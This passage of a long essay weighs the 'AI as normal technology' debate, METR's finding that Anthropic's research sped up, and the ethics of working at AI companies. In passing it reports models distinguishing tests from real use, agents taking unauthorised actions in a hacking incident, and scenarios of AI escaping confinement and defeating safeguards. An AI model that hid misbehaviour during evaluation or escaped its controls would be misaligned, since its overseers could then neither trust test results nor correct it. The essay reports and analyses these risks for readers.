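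But slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and added that they did not expect the transition to be smooth by default. While their argument about jobs and growth depends on the speed of adoption, their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on governments funding defences that they say governments have neglected.

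### Why AI might be different

A hospital that wanted the sepsis tool needed a contract, IT staff and training sessions, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion can just open one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because AI has general ability, people can use it in their existing work without an institution's permission, so the boldest users set the pace rather than the most careful. But these figures count users without showing how much anyone relied on the answers, a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor complained of.

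AI companies are among the boldest users of AI. They face little regulation, they know their own models better than anyone, and those models can do AI research. Better models could speed up the research that produces still better models, creating a feedback loop. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating this research compresses many years of progress into months. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years.

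Narayanan and Kapoor had answered that automation would gradually play a larger part in AI development, with no single moment at which AI began to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that continuous progress can still be very fast.

Neither side has much confidence in current methods for making models behave. Narayanan and Kapoor describe training models to refuse misuse as "extremely brittle". A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email filters, secure networks and institutions that check important decisions. The AI Futures Project thinks those defences will work while AI is close to human level but fail once it is far beyond that. On this view, no security measures can contain a system that is much cleverer than the people who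 designed them and is trying to escape. Similarly, security that stops ordinary criminals isn't enough for a government facing a hostile intelligence service, which also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

Much of the dispute depends on whether good behaviour when little is at stake predicts good behaviour later. The paperclip robot was easy to catch because it didn't try to hide. Girit, Hariharan and Shor studied 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability, and reported in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be, although a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily planning to deceive anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers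 can catch it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems.

The remaining worry is that competition will push AI companies to neglect safety. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers cut corners on safety to beat their rivals until regulation made them bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow that pattern, and they point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company, Waymo, pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. But regulators usually learned from accidents after they happened, and people might not survive a loss of control over superintelligence to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. Firms raced to make their feeds more compelling, researchers struggled to prove what harm this did, and regulators were slow to act. As the pessimists had predicted, Anthropic dropped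 its promise to pause on the grounds that rivals would carry on.

The AI Futures Project also argues that being unable to calculate a danger is no reason to act as if it were zero. In early March 2020, some observers thought a global pandemic was unlikely because it required several unproven assumptions. COVID is a convenient example, and the project concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. But even nuclear war, Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a risk that isn't speculative, is hard to put a number on. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

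### Where the predictions differ

| Subject | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | Takes decades, and is slowest where mistakes are costly | The boldest users set the pace, including AI companies, governments and armies |
| AI research | Automation increases gradually | A self-improving loop begins between about 2027 and 2035 |
| Limits of ability | AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting politics, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Nothing puts the limit at the human level |
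| Control | Familiar safeguards keep working as they improve | Safeguards buy time until AI far exceeds human ability |

For now, economic statistics do little to show which view is right. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who found American growth about average, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI. These findings match what Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted. But the AI Futures Project expects the largest early changes to happen inside AI companies, so ordinary figures for the whole economy are only weak evidence against its view. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if it doesn't resemble earlier technologies. The speed of research inside an AI company is a more useful test, because the two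 sides' predictions about it differ much sooner.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR, an independent testing group, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

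The main evidence is Anthropic's index of model ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

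The estimate depends heavily on the method and the models included. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers.

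Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubling of total progress implies a far larger boost to individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, better methods now have to supply three times as much as before (the total goes from ½ + ½ to ½ + 1½). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

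Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power:

output ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

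The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support, because Cotra chose the model for its simplicity and a different balance between labour and computing power would change the answer a great deal. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Still, the calculation shows why researchers' daily work might have to change by far more than a factor of two before their company's overall progress doubled.

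According to Cotra, Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration requires that the company observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research considerably faster but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unpublished version of that report hedged more and called it plausible that the pace had already doubled. Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met the threshold was a forecast about future models.

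Anthropic made that forecast about its own products nine days before its shares began trading, which is a reason for caution. But in August it had claimed less acceleration than METR thought plausible, and a company trying to exaggerate its progress would hardly have done that. The threshold also measures speed rather than danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

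The findings support the AI Futures Project most clearly on the speed of adoption. Inside Anthropic, AI came to do a large share of consequential work within a year or two, whereas factories took decades to adopt electricity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged the result to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and saw no clear bottleneck to full self-improvement within a year, but acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or an obstacle might still appear. METR did not measure whether faster research leads to superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it.

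Models under test have also taken unauthorised actions, and METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor now grant

Five days after METR published its assessment, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, while announcing a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They list four theses that they say define their worldview. The word "normal" does not appear in any of them, although their newsletter is still called *AI as Normal Technology*.

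Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology. They hold that the pace of its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They write that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. Their last thesis is that making models behave is only one defence among many, and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

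They place these views on a chart with two axes, which measure how seriously people take AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects. They argue that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics score high on the first and low on the second, since both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. People who want to protect existing professions and procedures from AI take the obstacles seriously but underrate AI's potential. Drug development shows what each side misses. AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

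Much of this was in the 2025 essay, but the emphasis has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote then that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts", because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement for early warning of its effects. In doing so, they concede that work inside the laboratories matters in its own right.

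Kapoor and colleagues have not conceded that AI self-improvement is near. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks where a computer can easily check success, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first experiments, they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

This is compatible with METR's result. If people choose the questions and judge the answers while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, research could go twice as fast even though no agent can write an acceptable paper alone. The two sides now disagree mainly about whether AI will soon choose the questions and judge the answers too. This dispute is narrower than the one in 2025, and repeated experiments might settle it. Their disagreement about whether safeguards would hold against a much more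 capable system is harder to test in advance.

### Harms that are already here

Some critics think both camps worry about the wrong things. In late 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Tufekci argued that researchers were neglecting harms such as chatbot addiction because they were preoccupied with artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition and may never exist. When an audience member objected that everybody already knew about the immediate risks, Tufekci answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Landymore describes the exchange in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*.

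Alex Reisner of The Atlantic had a similar complaint about the same conference. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, had warned that AI might one day deceive its creators or help powerful people sway public opinion, but he did not mention that fake videos were already affecting public debate. Reisner also found that many AI developers were working on tangible problems while people publicly discussed imagined ones. If so, an outsider who listens only to the most prominent voices may get a misleading idea of the work people do at these companies.

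The linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. On that view, "Is AI normal?" is a badly formed question, because translation software, a chatbot and a system that scores welfare claims have little in common beyond the label.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, objects on more practical grounds in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and do nothing to show which policies are realistic. But Butterick accepts that the opening of one such scenario, in which AI systems hack their way out of confinement, is plausible and already happening.

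Tufekci's objection is strongest as a complaint about what gets attention. A company that talks mainly about extinction can appear responsible while its chatbot harms lonely teenagers this year. But present harms don't make future ones less likely, and Tufekci's remark about what people discuss was an impression, not a count. The two concerns also don't always compete for resources. Accident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside researchers would help with both, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend all three whatever AI turns out to be.

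### One model, two uses

Suppose a programmer at a chain of bakeries uses Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic was selling in early 2026, to repair the checkout page. She reads the changes, tests them and can undo them. If she misses a mistake, the chain loses an afternoon's orders. This is the kind of adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a person is in charge and ordinary safeguards work.

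Inside Anthropic, an engineer can use the same model to write code for training its successor. The safeguards may look similar, but the work produces a more capable model, and a hidden flaw could carry over into it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 dealt with this use, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had asked staff how they used its models and had watched for signs that research was speeding up.

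METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found something very similar in its own assessment.

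Some people already doubted staff's own estimates of how much AI sped up their work. In the LessWrong discussion *wunan's Shortform*, one commenter cited an Anthropic document in which heavy users of a model reported a median twofold speed-up, but suspected that the number was inflated. Someone who replied rejected it outright, citing METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

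"Tool" is a fair word for what the bakery bought. Whether the model is also dangerous depends on what people use it for, how much of that work they still check, and what its successors turn out to be like. The catastrophic outcome can happen only if the acceleration continues, a later model pursues something its makers did not intend, and the safeguards around it fail. The bakery might also decide that it no longer needs a junior programmer. That harm could happen without any of those steps, and Tufekci would want someone to count it.

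The two uses are also connected by money, since the bakery's subscription helps pay for the chips that train the next model. An engineer at Anthropic who makes Claude better at repairing checkout pages will usually make it better at AI research too, whichever she had in mind when she took the job.

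## Joining judged by its consequences

Judged purely by results, that engineer's choice depends on how the world would differ if she turned the job down. Her motives count only if they change what she does. People who want to reduce catastrophic risk have argued about such choices for years, mostly in career guides and on internet forums. The fullest treatment is still the guide from 80,000 Hours, last substantially revised in August 2024. Its recommendation is "it's complicated", because a job at a frontier AI company may be the most useful one some readers could take, but some of these jobs may be extremely harmful.

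The organisation discloses in a footnote that a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Reasons to join

Safety researchers need models to study, and people inside AI companies can use the most capable ones before anyone else. Insiders also get more computing power and can talk to the people who built the system. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, adds that insiders can more easily get their ideas adopted. An outsider has to publish a paper and hope that someone at the company reads it and finds it good enough to change what they are doing, while an insider has a manager whose job includes arguing for the idea. If powerful AI is only a few years away, outsiders' ideas may not reach the companies in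 time.

According to the same post, though, most of the promising approaches to AI safety began outside the companies, which adopted them later. AI control, for example, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave, came from Redwood Research, a non-profit.

Some people also hope to influence the company from within. 80,000 Hours treats this as a bonus rather than a reason to join, and OpenAI's history suggests why. In spring 2024 several senior members of its safety team left, reportedly because they never got the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised them. If senior researchers could not get the company to keep a public promise, a new recruit probably won't change its decisions either.

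A broader argument holds that a careful company with the most capable models could show that strict testing is practical, warn governments with evidence from its own systems, and use early models for safety research. All this works better at the frontier, so the company has to keep up with its rivals. On this argument, anyone who helps such a company succeed, including the people who sell its subscriptions, does some good.

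Finally, joining can build what 80,000 Hours calls career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more useful later. One of its anonymous advisers argued that this could make even a job making models more powerful worthwhile. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so by this argument one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field's effort while learning a great deal. But a six-thousandth of a very large harm can still be large, and 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything.

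### Reasons to stay out

The main objection to joining an AI company is that the work speeds up AI development, which leaves everyone less time to make powerful AI safe. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument very powerful. It thinks a reasonable rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI while nobody knows how to make the result safe, but it allows exceptions.

Its most contested exception is hardware overhang. If chips keep accumulating while research is slow, a later breakthrough could run on all of them at once, and AI would then improve faster than if progress had been steady. So slowing down now could make the dangerous period shorter and more abrupt. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, objected that AI companies were themselves buying so many processors that supplies ran short, which encouraged manufacturers to make more.

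Ellen's main claim was that even safety researchers do net harm at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Techniques for controlling a model's behavior also make the model easier to sell. A study of a dangerous ability can give a colleague the idea of building it. Managers can move safety staff to product work. A visible safety team also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians, which critics call safetywashing.

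80,000 Hours disagreed in the same discussion, replying that even a non-safety job at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers. Another participant asked whether 80,000 Hours' job listings improved the companies' reputations, since readers know it as an organisation that wants people to do good. Nobody in the exchange had figures for how many engineers had joined a company because it had a safety team, so both sides were guessing at the size of this effect.

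### Whether the company does good, and whether the job does

A job can do net good at a company that does net harm, or the reverse. To judge the company, we would compare the world as it is with one in which the company had never existed, but to judge the job, we would leave the company in place and compare it with and without one employee. Someone who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model probably reduces risk even at a reckless company, while someone who writes that company's advertising probably doesn't.

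80,000 Hours therefore sets different tests for different jobs. For a role aimed directly at safety or security, the quality of the work matters most. In sales, design, recruitment or research on bigger models, almost all of a person's effect comes from helping the company succeed, so 80,000 Hours advises people to take these jobs only if they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it. It also advises them to give more weight to costly evidence of the company's intentions, such as large expenditures, than to what the company says.

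When he moved to Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the objection that nobody should work for an organisation that does more harm than good. Consequences alone don't support this objection, because the harm the company would do without a given employee is not a result of her joining. But if Ellen is right about safetywashing, it is harder to separate the effects of her joining from the effects of the company as a whole. A safety researcher's good name then helps the whole company, and the effects of her joining include those of the extra engineers and investors her name attracts.

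### What has changed since August 2024

When 80,000 Hours wrote its guide, it thought the companies might succeed "potentially in the next few decades". METR's findings at Anthropic point to a much faster pace. Having less time strengthens the case for joining, because safety work inside a company is more likely to reach the systems that matter. It also strengthens the case against, because each month of acceleration uses up a larger share of the time left.

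The companies have not solved the problem that safety staff join to work on. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. A reader could take this as an urgent reason to join the company or as a reason to stop helping it grow.

There is now better evidence on whether a careful company can lead by example, but it is mixed. 80,000 Hours had cited Anthropic's safety framework, after which OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. When it rewrote the framework in February, Anthropic (2026) counted this imitation as a success, along with the stronger filters it had built to stop its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. An outside analysis, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agrees that such frameworks became a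 foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly did not happen. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available before such studies finish. Meanwhile, the American government had moved towards prioritising competitiveness and growth.

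Each employee probably has less influence now, too. 80,000 Hours thought staff could best act as a company's conscience while it was small, and Anthropic is now far larger. Models write most of its code, so an ordinary programmer may add less than in 2024, while people who choose research questions and judge the results may add more. No one has measured these changes, but they make an old estimate of what "an engineer" contributes a poor guide to any particular job.

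### Replaceability

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, explained it with Sophie, an imaginary graduate who could take a competitive job as a doctor for a charity. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would save nine, she saves one extra life a week by taking the job.

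Subtracting what a replacement would have done also reduces the harm a person does. If Sophie turns down a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else takes it, and the company emits about as much carbon dioxide as before. If she accepts and gives much of her high salary to good charities, some people are better off and nobody is worse off. MacAskill's real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

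AI research doesn't fit this pattern well. A petrochemical plant emits much the same whoever works there, but an AI company hires a researcher because it thinks she will improve its models more than the other applicants would. The better she is, the harder she is to replace and the more she accelerates AI development. She could work badly on purpose, as Schindler did, but a company that can choose among excellent applicants wouldn't keep her for long.

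80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early years and later apologised for overselling it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) admits that the organisation had used the argument as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. The argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, and half of a great harm is still a great harm. Employers often can't find a suitable substitute and leave the job empty. The person who gets the offer is also likely to be better than the runner-up. In its guide to AI companies, 80,000 Hours adds that the companies' high pay and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent.

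That may be less true of safety teams. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that many more people want these jobs than the companies can hire, and that the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse. A junior safety researcher could therefore be easier to replace than an experienced specialist in training large models. This would weaken the case for joining to do safety work, which is usually stronger than the case for joining in any other role.

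The runner-up's next job matters as well. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the runner-up takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on. A full account would have to add up the effects of every step.

With invented figures, suppose an engineer would bring powerful AI forward by ten hours during her time at a company, and the runner-up would bring it forward by nine. If the company would certainly hire him in her place, she makes a difference of one hour. If there is a one-in-five chance that the job would stay empty, the expected difference is

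0.8 × 1 hour + 0.2 × 10 hours = 2.8 hours.

If she takes the job, his work may add to the total if he goes to a rival AI company, but probably won't if he goes to a hospital. A small change in an unknown probability has nearly tripled the answer, which is why 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to give it much weight.

People are also harder to replace when many of them make the same choice. Asked why it would help if less capable people filled these jobs, Ellen answered that it was a mistake to look at the individual decision. A company can hire the runner-up when one person declines, but if the thousand best candidates decline, it has to go a long way down its list, and everyone notices.

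### A worked example

To judge whether a few hours of acceleration is harmless, we need some idea of what effect an hour has. The inputs below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose that if powerful AI arrives a year earlier, the chance that it kills all 8 billion people alive rises by 2 percentage points, because safety researchers have one less year to work. That is 160 million additional expected deaths (2% of 8 billion). A year has 8,760 hours, so each hour of acceleration adds about 18,000 expected deaths.

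Suppose instead that powerful AI is safe and would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. Bringing it forward by a year would then save 6 million lives, or about 685 for each hour sooner it arrives.

An engineer who isn't sure which view is right can weight each result by how likely she thinks it is. Call her credence in the dangerous view *p*. An hour of acceleration does neither good nor harm on balance when

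*p* × 18,000 = (1 − *p*) × 685,

which gives a *p* of roughly 4%. At a credence of 1%, each hour saves about 500 lives on balance. At 10%, it costs about 1,200. So someone can think the normal-technology view is nine times as likely to be right and still conclude, on these inputs, that acceleration is harmful.

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Added chance of extinction if AI comes a year earlier | Share of yearly deaths AI would prevent | Credence at which acceleration becomes harmful |
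| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percentage points | A tenth | About 4% |
| 2 percentage points | All | About 27% |
| 0.2 percentage points | A tenth | About 27% |
| 0.2 percentage points | All | About 79% |

A similar calculation surprised a forum user who had expected to favour a pause in AI development. *Guys I might be an e/acc* (an e/acc is someone who wants AI built as fast as possible) uses the same figures of 60 million deaths a year and 8 billion people. The user guesses that powerful AI is 40 years away and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. Without a pause, 2.4 billion people die while waiting and the expected toll from AI is 800 million, for a total of 3.2 billion. With a pause, the figures are 3 billion and 400 million, for a total of 3.4 billion, which is 200 million more deaths. But this assumes that powerful AI would end ordinary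 death. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, the pause would save far more lives than it lost.

Safety work does good by lowering the chance of catastrophe. On the view that AI is dangerous, speeding it up by one hour raises that chance by about 2.3 in a million. A safety researcher whose methods also improve the product, and so speed AI up by an hour, does net good if her work lowers the chance by more than that. Suppose a thousand such researchers together lower it by one percentage point. Each contributes an average of ten in a million, or 80,000 expected lives saved, which outweighs a little over four hours of acceleration. If the methods are popular with customers and each researcher brings AI forward by ten hours, they do net harm. To the extent that others would have done the same work in their place, both the benefit and the harm are smaller, though not necessarily by the same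 proportion.

Many people distrust calculations like this, partly because one person's effect is far too small to observe. No experiment could show whether a researcher had raised or lowered the chance of extinction by ten in a million, or changed it at all. If the hardware-overhang argument is right, the 2-point input could even have the wrong sign. Because the stakes are so large, a tiny probability that nobody can check can outweigh everything else a person knows about a job, and by the same method anyone who has ever made computers slightly faster would also have done wrong.

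The sum also leaves out people who haven't been born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than saving billions of people sooner. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* replies that we know almost nothing about the distant effects of speeding AI up or slowing it down, so we should be very reluctant to impose definite harm on people alive today for benefits that might take billions of years to arrive in full.

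These objections count more against precise answers about one person than against the underlying comparison, since a 4% credence in the dangerous view isn't tiny, and Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of disaster higher. Someone who refuses to do the calculation still takes or declines the job, and in doing so relies on an unstated view of the odds. The calculation is more useful for finding which input a person's decision depends on than for producing a number of deaths.

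### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The argument so far counts acceleration as a harm. A company that thinks it is unusually careful can answer that stopping would only let a careless rival get there first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wrote that Anthropic had sought a middle way, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

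This justifies joining only if someone more dangerous is likely to build the same technology at about the same time. The careful company must also use its position to reduce the risk, and its own progress must not make the others hurry so much that the gain disappears.

The last condition is easy to forget, and the invented figures above show why it matters. Suppose a careless winner would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe and a careful one 10%. If the careful company's efforts raise its own chance of finishing first from 30% to 40%, they lower the overall risk by one percentage point (a tenth of the ten-point difference). If they also bring the finish forward by a year, they add two points. The careful company has then raised the overall risk by one point, even though it is safer than its rival. To break even, it would have to improve its chance of winning by 20 points.

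People at every company can also tell themselves this story, but *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that it "can't be true for all labs at once". Ellen asked whether OpenAI's haste with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects, and it hadn't.

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause with a forecast that rivals without strong safeguards would carry on. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", though the company thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

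The policy also describes when the premise would stop applying. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can contain the risk, it will at least match their safeguards, and delay if it has to. These are real conditions, but Anthropic judges whether they hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information. It can't see into its rivals' laboratories, so it will rarely have "clear evidence" that they are far behind. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

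Events in 2026 have tested the premise without settling it. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, as CTV News reported, so at least one rival will sometimes stop. But a two-week pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would stop for a year. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was by then winning the race. Anthropic had joined to restrain the leaders, but it had become one of them, and its rivals now had to match its speed too.

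Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, described colleagues who understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. NDTV quoted him as arguing that rushing to solve alignment during a race should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". That standard may be too high if a rival really is about to build something dangerous. But the worse the possible outcome, the more evidence people need that they have no better alternative. A coordinated slowdown is one alternative, and it is harder to dismiss when the heads of three leading companies say they want it.

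In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalled wondering early on whether to work in AI at all, and deciding that the size of the risk depended on how people built it. He argued that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. This is a good reason for careful people to be among the builders, but it doesn't show that they need to be ahead of the others.

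### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, helped build the atomic bomb because he thought someone worse would build it. *Leaving the Manhattan Project (2005)* quotes him as saying he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using such a weapon was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use it.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to make the bomb, and soon had doubts. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, explains that he thought the Germans were unlikely to finish first if the work was taking the Americans so long. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked but stayed because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be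 sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. Towards the end of the year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of the German threat. When Rotblat asked why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

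The argument about Japan may have been a good one, but it was not the reason they had joined. To judge it, they needed to ask whether Japan would surrender anyway and how many people the bomb would kill. They carried on for this new reason, often without reconsidering whether they should.

An AI engineer who joins because of careless rivals is in a similar position. But Germany was a single enemy whose defeat gave the argument a natural end, while AI companies have many competitors in several countries, so her reason for joining may last much longer. It may also stop being true gradually, as rivals adopt better safeguards or her employer abandons its own, and there may be no particular day when she has to choose. Like Rotblat, she depends on others for news of the competition. Managers who tell her that a rival is close behind may be right, but they also need her to keep working.

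80,000 Hours advises people in these jobs to keep friends and savings outside the company and to stay ready to leave. Rotblat's case suggests that it would also help to write down, before starting, what would make the reason for joining false. For someone who joined Anthropic to keep a careful company ahead, that might be a rival with better safeguards, an enforceable agreement to slow down, or Anthropic's failure to use a lead to make its models safer.

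The bomb project went on without Joseph Rotblat after he left. Judged only by how easily he could be replaced, his last months at Los Alamos hardly mattered. His later work mattered more. He moved into medical physics, took an exhibition on nuclear energy around Britain by train, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to reduce the danger of nuclear war. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

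## Joining judged by complicity, integrity and consent

Rotblat's departure did not slow the bomb, but many people think he was right to leave. If they are right, a job can be wrong even when refusing it changes nothing, and judging the choice only by its consequences leaves something out. The best-known attempt to explain what is missing uses a story about a chemist looking for work.

### George and the weapons laboratory

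In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man named George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more zealously.

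Utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces. By that standard George should obviously accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go a little slower. Williams thought this answer was wrong.

Williams thought utilitarians couldn't justify George's refusing the job by counting his guilt or the bad example he would set. If taking the job is right, guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards and can't count for much. And George isn't prominent enough for many people to follow his example.

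Utilitarians can also call George squeamish for refusing to take part while his rival makes better weapons. But George's discomfort expresses a judgement that the work is wrong. He would already have to be a utilitarian to treat that discomfort as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's.

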